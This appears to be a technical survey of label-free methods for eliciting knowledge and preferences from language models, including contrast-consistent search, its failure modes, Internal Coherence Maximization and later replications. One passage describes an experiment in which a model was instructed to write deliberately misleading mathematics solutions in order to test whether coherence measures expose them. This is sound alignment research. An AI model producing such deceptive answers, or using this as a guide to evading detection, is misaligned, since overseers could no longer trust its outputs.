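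Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true claims. If the probe puts two claims in different groups, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must produce a false claim. Whichever group the probe puts this joint claim in is then the false group. They present this as possible in principle, provided the model can handle such combinations. It would not help a scalar scorer, which scores individual answers and cannot evaluate a joint claim.

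### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Reversal is only one of many wrong solutions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for any yes-no feature of the questions, a probe that reports that feature can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. Let h be a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p+ = h and p− = 1 − h gives (1, 0) when h is 1 and (0, 1) when h is 0. Both loss terms are zero in either case, and the probe's answers match h exactly.

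A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any desired set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same total loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces both outputs, p+ and p−, with one minus their value, which leaves the loss on that pair unchanged. This applies the reversal argument to one pair at a time. With 1,000 questions, all 2^1000 possible sets of answers can have the same loss.

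The second proof needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards only outputs near 0, so a probe forced to give every text the same output would get the lowest loss by outputting 0.4, not 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also rewards outputs near 1.

The theorems show that these probes exist but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only use distinctions that the activations encode linearly, so it cannot produce most of the 2^1000 sets of answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what training finds in practice.

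### Planted words and Alice's opinion

The first experiment used movie reviews, with the word "Banana" added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without the extra words, CCS classified sentiment well using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. With the words added, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

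The second experiment added an opinion to the prompt, which introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough for Chinchilla and for T5, an older Google model, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the opinion matches the one in the proposed answer, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs.

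A third experiment avoided this simple cue. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topic of each text correctly unless the text was about a company. She answered those wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, but they remained accurate on other topics.

Preference data can contain similar distractions. For example, if many prompts state the user's view, a probe could learn to prefer the answer that agrees with the user. It would have a low loss despite learning the wrong feature, so researchers could not detect the problem from the loss alone.

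### Cluster-Norm and other replies

The result with planted words is puzzling at first, because both texts in a contrast pair contain the same planted word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and incur a high consistency loss. The explanation offered by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, is that models can also encode combinations of features. One such combination is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. It takes opposite values within each contrast pair, and ordinary normalisation does not remove it:

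| Proposed answer and planted word | Raw value | After ordinary normalisation | After normalising by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, Banana | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Negative, Banana | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Positive, Shed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Negative, Shed | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The proposed remedy, Cluster-Norm, averages the two activations in each contrast pair, clusters the pairs by these averages, and normalises the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. If the clusters correspond to the planted words, the combined feature is constant within each normalised group, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

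With Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% on reviews with planted words, and from 56% to 77% on reviews with Alice's opinion. Probes trained on labels reached 94% and 85%, respectively. Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem less severe than Farquhar's team had reported. Only a few of the Mistral probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although their accuracy on sentiment still fell. Laurito's team could not reproduce the result with Alice's dislike of companies on three models.

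Cluster-Norm did not make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, compared with 65% and 76% with Cluster-Norm. Cluster-Norm also assumes that the average of a contrast pair carries no information about the correct answer. This may be false for preferences, because both texts contain the same two answers, so their average could reflect which answer is better. If the clusters separated pairs on that basis, normalisation would remove the distinction the probe is meant to find.

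Another reply, from Burns in 2022, is that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so researchers could list the candidates and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. The list could be even longer for preferences, since every common taste in answers gives a consistent ranking. But choosing from a list would take far fewer labels than training from scratch, so the proposal may be useful even if the list is long.

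### Results on preference pairs

Wen and colleagues tested CCS as a baseline on three tasks. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers, it scored 53%. It did better at judging whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true (63% on TruthfulQA) and whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (67% on GSM8K). All three scores were well below those of their own method, Internal Coherence Maximization.

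Even these scores overstate CCS's accuracy, because they are the highest across all tested layers of the network and both directions of the probe. Accuracy varied widely between layers, and choosing the best one requires labels. The Alpaca result could easily be due to chance. On a test set of 933 pairs, the best of ten classifiers guessing independently at random would average about 53% if each were scored in its better direction.

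CCS training also does not reliably produce an accurate probe on every dataset. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found this with probes trained on a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, from 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This helps if the probe with the lowest loss is accurate, but the theorems above show that it need not be.

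*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports more encouraging results from probes that compare texts using the differences between paired activations. The unsupervised probes consistently beat calibrated prompting across several families of open models, so activations can carry useful information about preferences that prompting doesn't capture. Supervised probes did better still when a limited number of labels were available.

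### From pairs to rankings

CCS gives yes-no answers, but a reward model needs scores that can rank any number of responses. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to tasks such as ordering countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. Their simplest version applies the original loss to questions of the form "Is A more than B?", which requires running the language model on every pair. To avoid this, the other versions run the model on each item separately, with a text such as "The size of Canada is [MASK]", and train a probe to give the item a score s between 0 and 1. They tried three new objectives for training this probe.

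The first is a margin loss, which simplifies to

loss = max(0, 0.2 − |s(A) − s(B)|)

The objective penalises any gap smaller than 0.2 between two items' scores, whichever item scores higher. The penalty is 0.2 when the scores are equal and zero once the gap reaches 0.2, so widening the gap further doesn't reduce the loss. Together with the limited range of the scores, this keeps the gaps from growing indefinitely.

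The triplet loss uses three items and compares the distances from one of them, C, to the other two:

loss = max(0, 0.2 − | |s(C) − s(A)| − |s(C) − s(B)| |)

If A, B and C score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, C is 0.7 from A and 0.4 from B, and the loss is zero. If C lies exactly halfway between A and B, the loss is 0.2. Stoehr and colleagues added another margin to stop C and the item closest to it from collapsing onto the same score.

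The third objective applies to the whole list at once. For four items, it sets four thresholds and encourages four items to pass the first, three to pass the second, two to pass the third and one to pass the last. A separate confidence term pushes each item clearly above or below each threshold. These counts discourage giving every item the same rank, but any order of the four items satisfies them, including the reverse of the correct one.

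Stoehr and colleagues tested these probes on six datasets. With two small models of about 100 million parameters each, the probes outperformed prompting, and the triplet loss did best on average. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probes and prompting performed similarly. When the team trained probes on some rankings and tested them on others, the unsupervised probes did almost as well as supervised ones, which suggests that the directions they learned carry over between similar tasks.

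The evaluation treats a ranking and its reverse as the same, which inflates scores for short lists. If it picks the better direction separately for each list, a random ordering of five items gets about 66% of the pairs right on average. This choice also inflates the correlation between predicted and true rankings.

Stoehr and colleagues argue that Farquhar and colleagues' objections matter less for ranking, because their goal is accurate rankings rather than proof of what a model knows. Labelled test data can show whether a probe ranks well, but the training objectives do not discourage it from learning a wrong feature. The prompts in Stoehr and colleagues' experiments also named the criterion, such as size or price, whereas "better" can refer to many qualities of an answer at once.

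## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels that predict one another

Contrast-Consistent Search links only the two texts in each contrast pair, so a different arbitrary rule could decide each question. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) links all the labels in a dataset. Wen and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, search for a set of True and False labels in which a base model can predict each label from all the others. These predictions come from the model's ordinary output rather than a probe on its activations, so what the model has learned about words such as "true" and "helpful" can affect which labels the method selects.

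### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM uses the base model as a True/False classifier. Each example ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model assigns probabilities to "True" and "False" as the next word. Each preference pair appears in both orders, which gives two claims.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. ICM hides one label, puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt, and measures the probability of the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

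P = Σ log p(label i | example i and all other labelled examples)

P is never positive, and it reaches 0 only if every label is certain given the rest. The other part of the score counts contradictions:

I = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is 1 if the labels of examples i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Since i and j both run over the whole dataset, each contradictory pair counts twice. The full score is

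U = αP − I

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency.

For preferences, labels contradict each other when both orders of a pair have the same label. Wen and colleagues state this rule only for two True labels, but their worked example requires the labels to differ, which also rules out two False labels. For mathematics and factual questions, labels contradict each other only when two different answers to the same question are both labelled True, so labelling every solution False is consistent.

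### A worked example with two pairs

Suppose a dataset has two preference pairs, each in both orders, which makes four claims. The probabilities here are invented. A language model assigns each label a probability of 0.95 if all four are True, because it readily continues a run of identical labels. The probability is 0.85 if the labels are correct and 0.6 if they are reversed.

| Labelling | Probability of each label | P | I | U at α = 1 | U at α = 50 |
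|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |
| Correct | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | −32.5 |
| Reversed | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |

The correct labelling scores higher than same-label collapse at α = 1, but collapse scores much higher at α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from. The ranking switches at an α of about 9, so their fallback values of 20 and 30 would not help here either. More data would not help if the probabilities stayed the same, because P and I would grow in proportion. Removing one contradiction raises the score by 2 points, which at α = 50 equals the effect of raising P by only 0.04. A fall in a single label's probability from 0.95 to 0.91 would cancel this gain.

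The reversed labelling scores lower than the correct one at both settings, a result that no objective built only from confidence and consistency can produce. The difference comes from the base model, which gives "True" a higher probability than "False" after "honesty is more harmless than lying". The size of the difference depends on the model. A model that picks up patterns quickly from its prompt might predict reversed labels almost as well as correct ones after seeing enough of them.

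ICM has no comparable defence against a wrong feature. If the labels followed length and the model predicted each one with probability 0.9, P would be −0.42 with no contradictions, and these labels would score higher than labels that followed quality at every α. Indifference cannot arise during the search because every claim must be labelled True or False, nor can scale growth, because a label has no margin.

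### The search

A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible labellings, far too many to compare. ICM therefore uses a search based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum, and does so less often as the search goes on.

1. Give random labels to eight examples and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may be new or already labelled. A new example gets about 100 times the usual chance if a consistency rule ties it to a labelled one.
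3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions this creates.
5. Compute the change in U, written Δ. Keep the new labels if U has risen. Otherwise keep them with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Return to step 2.

The temperature T at iteration n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a floor of 0.01. It falls from 10 at the start to 1.8 at iteration 100 and 1.3 at iteration 1,000. The search would therefore accept a 5-point drop 61% of the time at first, 6% of the time at iteration 100 and 2% at iteration 1,000.

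The search starts with eight labels as a compromise. Without labels in the prompt to show the task, the model's predictions are almost random. Starting with random labels for the whole dataset, or with the model's own initial predictions, often trapped the search in a poor solution.

Wen and colleagues lower α when the search rejects too many new labels. Every new label adds a negative term to P, and a high α magnifies it. At α = 50, a label with a probability of 0.85 lowers the score by 8.1 points unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. At iteration 100, the search would keep such a label only about 1% of the time, compared with 16% at α = 20. Wen and colleagues adjust α by watching the speed of the search, without any validation labels.

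The repair in step 4 takes two contradictory claims, tries each consistent combination of labels for them and picks the one with the highest U. Wen and colleagues added it because maximising U alone still left many contradictions, as we would expect from the worked example at α = 50. Repairing before scoring also means that when a new correct label conflicts with an older wrong one, the search can change the older label instead of rejecting the new one.

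In the published pseudocode, however, a repair takes effect only if it raises U. It might therefore fail to fix a dataset in which every label is already True, because changing one label could lose more in predictability than the 2 points it gains. The step should work best early, before a long run of identical labels builds up in the prompt. Sampling the reverse of a labelled claim soon after the claim itself helps, because it reveals contradictions while there are still few labels.

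On samples of 128 examples, the search took between 2.0 and 3.9 iterations per label. Each iteration requires a lot of compute, because calculating P exactly means predicting every current label again.

### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca, with 2,048 to 2,560 training examples per task. Golden labels are the benchmark's own. The human labels for Alpaca come from one annotator per pair, while the test labels are majority votes of four. The GPT-4o labels are the most common of ten sampled from that model for each example. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

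| Task | ICM | Golden labels | Single human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
| Alpaca: which answer is better? | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Blogs: which author is male? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

ICM scores within about one point of golden labels wherever the table reports both. The blog task tests an ability at which models are better than people. Five annotators scored only 60% on it, so their labels would have been unreliable for training.

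The Alpaca result matters most for reward models, but it is less decisive than the substantial win Wen and colleagues describe. The gap is 2.5 points, and with 933 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of pairs alone. ICM at least matched labels from one annotator per pair. The team had no more careful labels for training, such as the majority votes in the test set, so how ICM compares with those is unknown.

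The team at first thought the results were too good to be true. To rule out an accidental leak of the labels, they reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one co-author reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also considered whether Llama's pretraining data had included the benchmarks. As evidence that it had not, they note that the base models scored only 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K without examples. This is weak evidence, since ICM's success shows that a model can score far below its ability when given no examples.

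### What the ablations show

Starting the search from wrong labels did surprisingly little damage when Wen and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model. Random labels worked about as well on average as correct ones, with slightly more variation, and entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop in accuracy. Whereas a scorer that starts out reversed tends to stay reversed under entropy minimisation, ICM can revisit its early labels, and the base model's understanding of the claims pulls them back towards the truth.

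Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models simply tolerate noisy labels. They randomly changed some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts containing ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes form a pattern the model can learn, while random mistakes only make the task less clear. This helps if the pattern is close to the truth, but if the model systematically misunderstands the task, training on its labels would reinforce the misunderstanding.

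Removing the consistency rule lowered TruthfulQA accuracy only moderately, since the search rarely collapsed to a single label. On Alpaca, it almost always did. A likely reason is that the base model finds preference claims harder to judge, so the correct labels are less predictable and identical labels can more easily outscore them. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to ICM's success and that the rule mainly reduces variation between runs, but the rule was close to indispensable for preference pairs. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later compared ICM with simpler methods to examine which of its parts matter.

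ICM also fails when the desired preference has low salience. Wen and colleagues built a dataset around an imaginary reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem per pair used the word "sun", and the instructions were only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than chance with the 70-billion-parameter model. A high score does not rule out this failure, because labels that follow some ordinary idea of a good poem could also predict one another very well.

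### Reward models for Claude

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models for Claude assistants. The two versions of their paper describe different experiments.

In the first version, from June 2025, Wen and colleagues drew nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 of them, using the older Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model trained on those 6,000 then labelled the rest, and the team trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

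The team then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model, for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They compared the assistants' answers using the reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons. Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. The experiment shows an advantage early in training with a small reward model, but not whether that advantage would last.

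The second version replaces this experiment with one that uses a larger model and fewer comparisons. Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs with the Claude 4 Sonnet base model, then trained that model as a reward model. They trained assistants for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and scored their answers to RewardBench prompts with the reward model of Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels are especially good. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on the chat categories.

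With 5,000 training pairs each, reward models trained on ICM labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but lower on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of RewardBench, difficult chat comparisons and mathematics, where most of the reward models scored near chance but Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM compared better when human labels were scarce. Training on its labels for 5,000 pairs beat training on 512 human labels by about 15 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

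Both versions used another Anthropic reward model to evaluate the assistants. Its preferences probably resemble those in Anthropic's human labels, so any bias should favour the human-supervised assistants. But the experiments didn't ask people which assistant they preferred, so the results only measure agreement with a reward model.

### A variant for long texts

The Claude 4 experiment also used a different algorithm. The original ICM must fit many labelled examples into one prompt, which is impractical when each example runs to thousands of tokens. The scalable variant measures predictability by fine-tuning instead:

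1. The base model labels every example without any worked examples in its prompt.
2. Within each group of linked claims, the most confident label stands and the others change to agree with it.
3. A random split divides the data into several parts, keeping linked claims together.
4. For each part, the team trains a fresh copy of the model on all the other parts and uses it to relabel the held-out part. Step 2 then removes any contradictions.
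5. The team merges the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats from step 3.

Keeping linked claims together stops a model from training on "B is better than A" and then labelling "A is better than B" from memory.

The variant no longer computes U or has a step for accepting or rejecting each change. It starts from the model's first guesses for the whole dataset, one of the starting points from which the original search often got stuck. It is closer to repeated self-training with held-out data than to annealing, so the Claude 4 results don't show how well the original search would work at that scale.

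Even a successful search depends on people to say what the labels should mean. Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in their summary of the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation* that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model and still needs human input, such as a description of the task. They propose combining it with a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant. ICM would label which answer follows each principle better, and people would check that the model had interpreted the principle as intended.

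### Moral judgements

When an instruction is vague, the meaning of "better" depends on the model, which matters most for questions on which people disagree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements, using four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 yes-or-no questions from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. They were more accurate than labels from the chat versions of the same models, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

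Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several schools of moral thought. On commonsense morality, Mistral-7B improved from 67% without examples to 96% with ICM. On the utilitarian questions, it improved only from 49% to 60%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The format may also contribute. The utilitarian task, the closest in ETHICS to a preference pair, asks which of two situations is more pleasant, and the difference can be slight. In one example, a game of hide and seek either makes a younger brother giggle or tires him out enough for a nap.

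They also tested for social bias by pairing human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". ICM's labels were wrong in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for the chat models. This test suits ICM unusually well because the correct label for a given right is the same for every group. A method that rewards predictable labels will tend to give every group the same label, even if it is no more accurate about the rights themselves.

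Finally, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples and trained a reward model, which then labelled the rest of a training set of about 199,000. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, slightly below one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it nevertheless won 71.7% of comparisons against an assistant trained with the human-supervised reward model. They do not name the judge when describing this comparison, so the win is hard to interpret, especially as the less accurate reward model produced the winner.

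### Values of particular groups

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, make the disagreement explicit by naming a group in the prompt. ICM then labels answers according to what that group would say or prefer. The groups include 13 countries, American political affiliations and four types of user, such as people who want brief, factual replies. The labelled examples go into the prompt of a chat model, which answers new questions for the same group.

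With Llama-3.1-70B, ICM's labels worked about as well as real ones. Accuracy was 71.7% against 71.2% on a survey of national opinions, 81.9% against 81.0% on American political opinions, and 78.7% against 79.2% on pairs of answers for the four types of user. Naming the group probably explains why ICM works here but failed on the poems. A model can't guess from the word "better" that a reader likes poems about the sun, but it could easily do so if the prompt described the reader.

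Mahbub and colleagues also repeated the test after randomly altering ICM's labels to make them less coherent, while keeping their accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. Scores fell by about eight points on each of the two surveys and by less on the other tasks. The researchers conclude that coherence matters more than accuracy, but they never tested whether a gain in coherence could outweigh a loss in accuracy. Because accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions, the experiment supports only the narrower claim that scattered errors do more harm than errors that fit a pattern.

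The method worked less well for some groups and models. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made results for Brazil worse. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, performed worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little text about some populations to represent their opinions well.

A few human labels helped with this problem. For each of the three countries with the lowest scores, the team ran ICM on four splits of the data, supplied the true answer to the question with the least predictable label in each split, and reran the search with that answer fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%. Labelling randomly chosen questions instead gave 42%. Each search used one fixed random seed, so some of this jump may be luck. Still, the result suggests that ICM's predictability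 scores can show where a human label would be most useful.

### A theory of coherence

Why labels that predict one another should also be true is the subject of Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability of producing them one after another, with each answer conditioned on those before it:

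coherence = Σ log₂ p(answer i | answers 1 to i − 1)

The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to describe the whole set, so the most coherent set is also the most compressible. ICM instead conditions each label on all the others, including later ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two objectives nearly agree when there are many answers and each adds only a little information about the rest.

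Mutual predictability and coherence can rank a set of labels and its reversal differently. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a fully correct set of labels, 0.1 to the fully reversed set and 0 to any mixture. In either set, each label is certain once all the others are known, so both sets have a perfect mutual predictability of 0. Coherence also counts how well the model predicts the first label without seeing any others, so it is −0.15 bits for the correct set and −3.32 for the reversed one. ICM can therefore fail to distinguish correct labels from reversed ones when the labels determine one another most strongly.

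The main theoretical result concerns learning from some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Let L be the description length of a set of answers in bits and N the number of labelled examples, drawn at random. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy on the labelled examples differs from accuracy on the whole set by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, a 10-bit description limits the gap to 11 percentage points, and a 100-bit description limits it to 32. A set of answers with a short description is therefore less likely to fit the labelled examples by luck. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the starting model closest to the distribution that generated the true answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy. They assume that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that distribution.

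These results rest on several assumptions:

- The order of the answers must not affect their joint probability. This holds for exact Bayesian inference but only approximately for in-context learning and fine-tuning, and nobody has bounded the error.
- The result about the best starting model applies when δ is extremely small, meaning that it concerns the worst outcomes. Qiu and colleagues stress that maximising a lower bound does not make a method the best in practice.
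- The bound needs labelled examples of the task, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies the missing supervision, but the claim that maximising coherence alone gives an equivalent result is a conjecture with a heuristic argument behind it.

The true answers must also be fairly coherent according to the starting model. Qiu and colleagues require them to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from that model, and accept that the search may otherwise settle on a set that is coherent but false. This condition seems too weak when there are no labels, because the search returns the most coherent set it can find. A false set can be more coherent than the true one even when the true one is well above average.

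In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of related mathematics problems, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The small model gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it considered each solution separately, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. The misleading solutions came from an explicit instruction to deceive, so lies that a model learns in training might be harder to detect.

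In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, each time using its answers to the other problems as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Early attempts sometimes collapsed, which Qiu and colleagues prevented by drawing half of the revisions from the model's original predictions.

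In one example of coherence without quality, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent 2,048 rounds revising its answers to a set of 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The answers grew more alike in tone, and the model ended up describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results in the same direction. Their remedies for excessive optimisation are to stop early, use fewer questions or raise the temperature of the search. Deciding how far to apply any of these requires a way to measure the quality of the answers.

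## Replications and stress tests of coherence methods

Wen and colleagues' results do not show which parts of ICM are necessary. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler label-free methods to find out, using the same four datasets, the same Llama 3.1 base models and similar settings. In February, five of the six researchers published a second study, which tests label-free methods under less favourable conditions. Both studies came partly out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where many of ICM's developers work, so they are not fully independent checks.

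### Which parts of ICM do the work

Shrivastava and colleagues left out ICM's scoring of mutual predictability and tested its other ingredients, alone and in combination:

- *Random labels*: the prompt contains a few training examples, half labelled True and half False at random.
- *Bootstrapping*: the model labels a batch with no examples in its prompt. These predictions become the labels in 8-example prompts for a new batch, and the new predictions then go into longer prompts, with up to 128 examples.
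- *Enforced consistency*: each claim gets a truth score, which is higher the more the model favours "True" over "False". When claims contradict one another, the one with the highest score gets the label True and the others get False.

Enforced consistency matters a good deal for preference pairs. Suppose a model tends to answer "True" and gives a truth score of 1.4 to "A is better" and 0.9 to "B is better". If the claims are judged separately, both are labelled true. The consistency rule uses only the difference of 0.5, so the bias towards "True" cancels out and A is preferred. This makes a True/False classifier anti-symmetric, like a scalar scorer, and so protects it against same-label collapse.

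The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between an untrained model with no examples and the same model with golden labels. The ranges show variation across datasets. For fine-tuning, the training labels are the model's predictions with each kind of prompt.

| Method | Gap closed with examples in the prompt | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
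| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels help because the examples still show the model what the task is and how to answer. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61% with four examples, about 10 points above the score without examples. With golden labels, accuracy kept rising up to 16 examples, reaching about 68%. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of prompting with golden labels, so label quality hardly affects this test. Fine-tuning on predictions made without examples and then made consistent also came close to golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. ICM's result on Alpaca is therefore weaker evidence for its search than it first appears, since much simpler methods do nearly as well.

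Another idea was that ICM succeeds by labelling easy examples before hard ones. Shrivastava and colleagues imitated this by keeping only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions from each batch of 512. Selecting by confidence helped on TruthfulQA after one round of bootstrapping, but after further rounds it was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

Part of the original gap also came from the prompt. The format in ICM's published code ended with a space, which in Llama's training data usually comes at the end of a text only when a number follows. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when its examples had random labels. On the blog task, the untrained model scored about 75%, compared with the 65% Wen and colleagues reported, and many golden examples gave about 78% instead of 80%. This reduces the gap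 that a label-free method could close from 15 points to about 3. ICM's scores may be too low for the same reason, so small differences between ICM and the new baselines are weak evidence that one is better.

The baselines cast doubt on the need for the compute-heavy search, but mutual predictability could still matter. Bootstrapping chooses each new label based on existing ones, which tends to raise mutual predictability without computing it. The scalable variant that Wen and colleagues used for Claude 4 Sonnet also suggests that the search may not be needed, because it consists mainly of repeated relabelling with enforced consistency.

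### A consistency rule that leaks the answers

The TruthfulQA results have a more serious problem, because ICM's consistency rule for that dataset uses the correct labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their correct labels match, and opposite labels if the correct labels differ. The rule for mathematics instead relies on the text of the solutions, since two solutions with different final answers cannot both be right.

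Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the leak with a question about the largest European city that does not host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow, which all have the same correct label. A model may have low confidence about one of these cities but high confidence that London is a seat of government. Once it labels London False, the rule makes the other answers False too. The leak can also affect the search through mutual predictability. The answers plainly contradict one another, so a prompt that labels them all True is likely to be implausible to the model, which favours correctly labelling them all False.

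Shrivastava's team kept this rule to make its results comparable, so its consistent baselines may benefit from it too. The leak also weakens the evidence that an ICM search starting from wrong labels usually recovers, because Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA. The leak cannot account for all of ICM's accuracy on that dataset, since removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately. Alpaca has no such leak, because the two claims in a preference pair contradict each other whatever the correct answer is.

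### More data helps golden labels and not pseudo-labels

GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by around 10 points. The label-free methods improved by less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. On a balanced test set, accuracy that low could result from same-label collapse, ranking by an irrelevant feature, or guessing.

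The small runs may have ended before their instability could show. The model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then uses its new weights to label the next 512. A full run of three passes through 2,000 examples takes about 12 rounds, while a single pass through 30,000 examples with the same batch size takes about 59. An error that training strengthens slightly in each round therefore has far more time to spread in the larger run.

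Creating all the labels once and then training on that fixed set avoided the collapse, but the larger set still gave no improvement over the smaller one. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a small run mostly draws out what the model already knows, while a large run with golden labels probably teaches it something new. Pseudo-labels come from the model's existing knowledge, so more of them add little.

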